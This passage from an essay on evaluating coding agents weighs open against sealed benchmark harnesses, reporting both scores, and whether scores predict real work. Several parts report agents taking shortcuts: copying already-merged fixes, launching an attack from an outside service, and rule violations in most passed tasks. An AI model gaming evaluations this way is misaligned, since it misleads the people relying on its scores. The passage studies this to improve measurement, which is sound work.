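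Jain is more flexible, saying that broad access "may be part of the task" when an evaluation is meant to test how well an agent uses the surroundings of a real codebase. Jain says evaluators should decide what to measure, build the harness to match and report the set-up. CAISI similarly notes that full internet access may be the most realistic way to find the upper limit of what a model can do at work. However, it now runs coding tests fully offline, while letting agents in hacking tests install packages and visit a list of approved sites.

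This position fits the cases best, because the same lookup can be fair in one test and a shortcut in another. Its weakness is that an evaluator can describe a set-up perfectly even if readers learn little from it about the work they care about. For example, giving an agent open access to merged fixes is a poor way to test it on unsolved bugs, even if the report discloses this in its first line. Shao and colleagues' question about what the agent needed to succeed is still the right way to check whether the access fits the claim.

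### Fixing the rules and reporting both scores

Evaluators should at least choose the permitted resources before they see any results. In the invented example, an evaluator who chose afterwards could defend reporting any of four gaps for Agent A, from 0 to 38 points. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) advises designers to declare the "retrieval boundary", which presumably means what the agent may look up. CAISI wants benchmark developers to document both the access an agent should have and the rules its prompt should contain. It learned the value of this after running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation hadn't clearly specified whether to allow internet access, and CAISI noticed the difference only by reading other evaluators' transcripts.

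Clear rules also make shortcuts easier for reviewers to detect. When CAISI gave its AI reviewers the improved prompts, they raised fewer false alarms. But no one can list every shortcut in advance, and few designers would have thought to prohibit an attack launched from an outside service. Designers therefore have to revise the rules as agents find new shortcuts, and scores from before and after a revision aren't directly comparable.

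If evaluators report the open and sealed scores together, readers can choose for themselves. Suppose a share q of someone's tasks already have an answer that the agent could find. If those tasks are otherwise no easier or harder than the rest, a rough forecast of the agent's pass rate is:

q × open score + (1 − q) × sealed score

Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% in the standard harness and 73.0% in the strict one. With these scores, the estimate is about 74% if a tenth of the tasks have findable answers and about 80% if half do. A company that mostly maintains old open-source software might have a fairly high q, while one writing new products might have a q near zero.

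The forecast may be too low for an agent that will have internet access at work, because the strict harness also removed documentation that would help with unsolved bugs. Open scores are also harder to reproduce, since the web changes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found tasks that agents failed because they ran into dead search engines or tests meant to block bots.

### Predicting work that has no answer yet

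An evaluator can choose between the scores more directly by checking which one best predicts how agents do on new work. Berndt and colleagues call this predictive validity, meaning that a measurement predicts the outcomes it should be related to. In the invented example, suppose Agent A went on to fix 61% of a company's open bugs and Agent B fixed 66%. The scores with documentation, 60 and 65, would have predicted these results best, so the evaluator would have a reason to use them for that kind of work.

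Evaluators sometimes run a weaker check, comparing results on public tasks with results on held-out ones. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that 24 entries ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with a Kendall's tau of 0.88. If there were no ties, about 94% of pairs were in the same order. This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on the particular tasks, but it can't show that shortcuts are harmless, because agents could take the same shortcuts on both sets.

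*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) came closest to testing a score against real work. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of these developers on GitHub, where programmers propose changes as pull requests and someone merges the accepted ones into the project. To account for anything else that changed over the same weeks, Hua compared them with another 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

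Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua also looked at five ordinary model upgrades and found that the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2), although newer models typically scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

The extra benchmark points may not have come from shortcuts. Luo and colleagues found violations in 73% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Fable 5 passed in their sample, but Opus 4.8 copied many fixes too. Hua's main measure also could hardly have detected a real improvement. Before Fable 5's release, its future users already had 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so a rise of 10.8 points was impossible. Developers had merged their own work in 95% of a sample of 2,019 pull requests, so a merge mostly shows that they were satisfied with it. Developers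 with access to Fable 5 also didn't use it for everything, which dilutes any effect.

Hua also measured the share of pull requests that failed an automated check, which doesn't depend on the author's approval. After the upgrades, that share changed by 0.3 points (interval −1.4 to 2.0). This is slightly better evidence that the newer models made little difference, though developers may also have given them harder work.

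Hua used only published scores, and no study appears to have compared open and sealed scores as predictors. Such a study should focus on agents that the two scores rank differently, since most agents do well or badly on both. One suitable pair is in Cursor's results for SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2.5 beat Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by 2.8 points in the standard harness but lost to it by 4.5 points in the strict one.

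An experimenter could give both agents the same newly reported bugs from private repositories, with normal internet access, and have maintainers review the repairs without knowing which agent wrote them. If exactly one agent succeeded on a fifth of the bugs, and the agents' true success rates differed by 4.5 percentage points, the experiment would need about 770 bugs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
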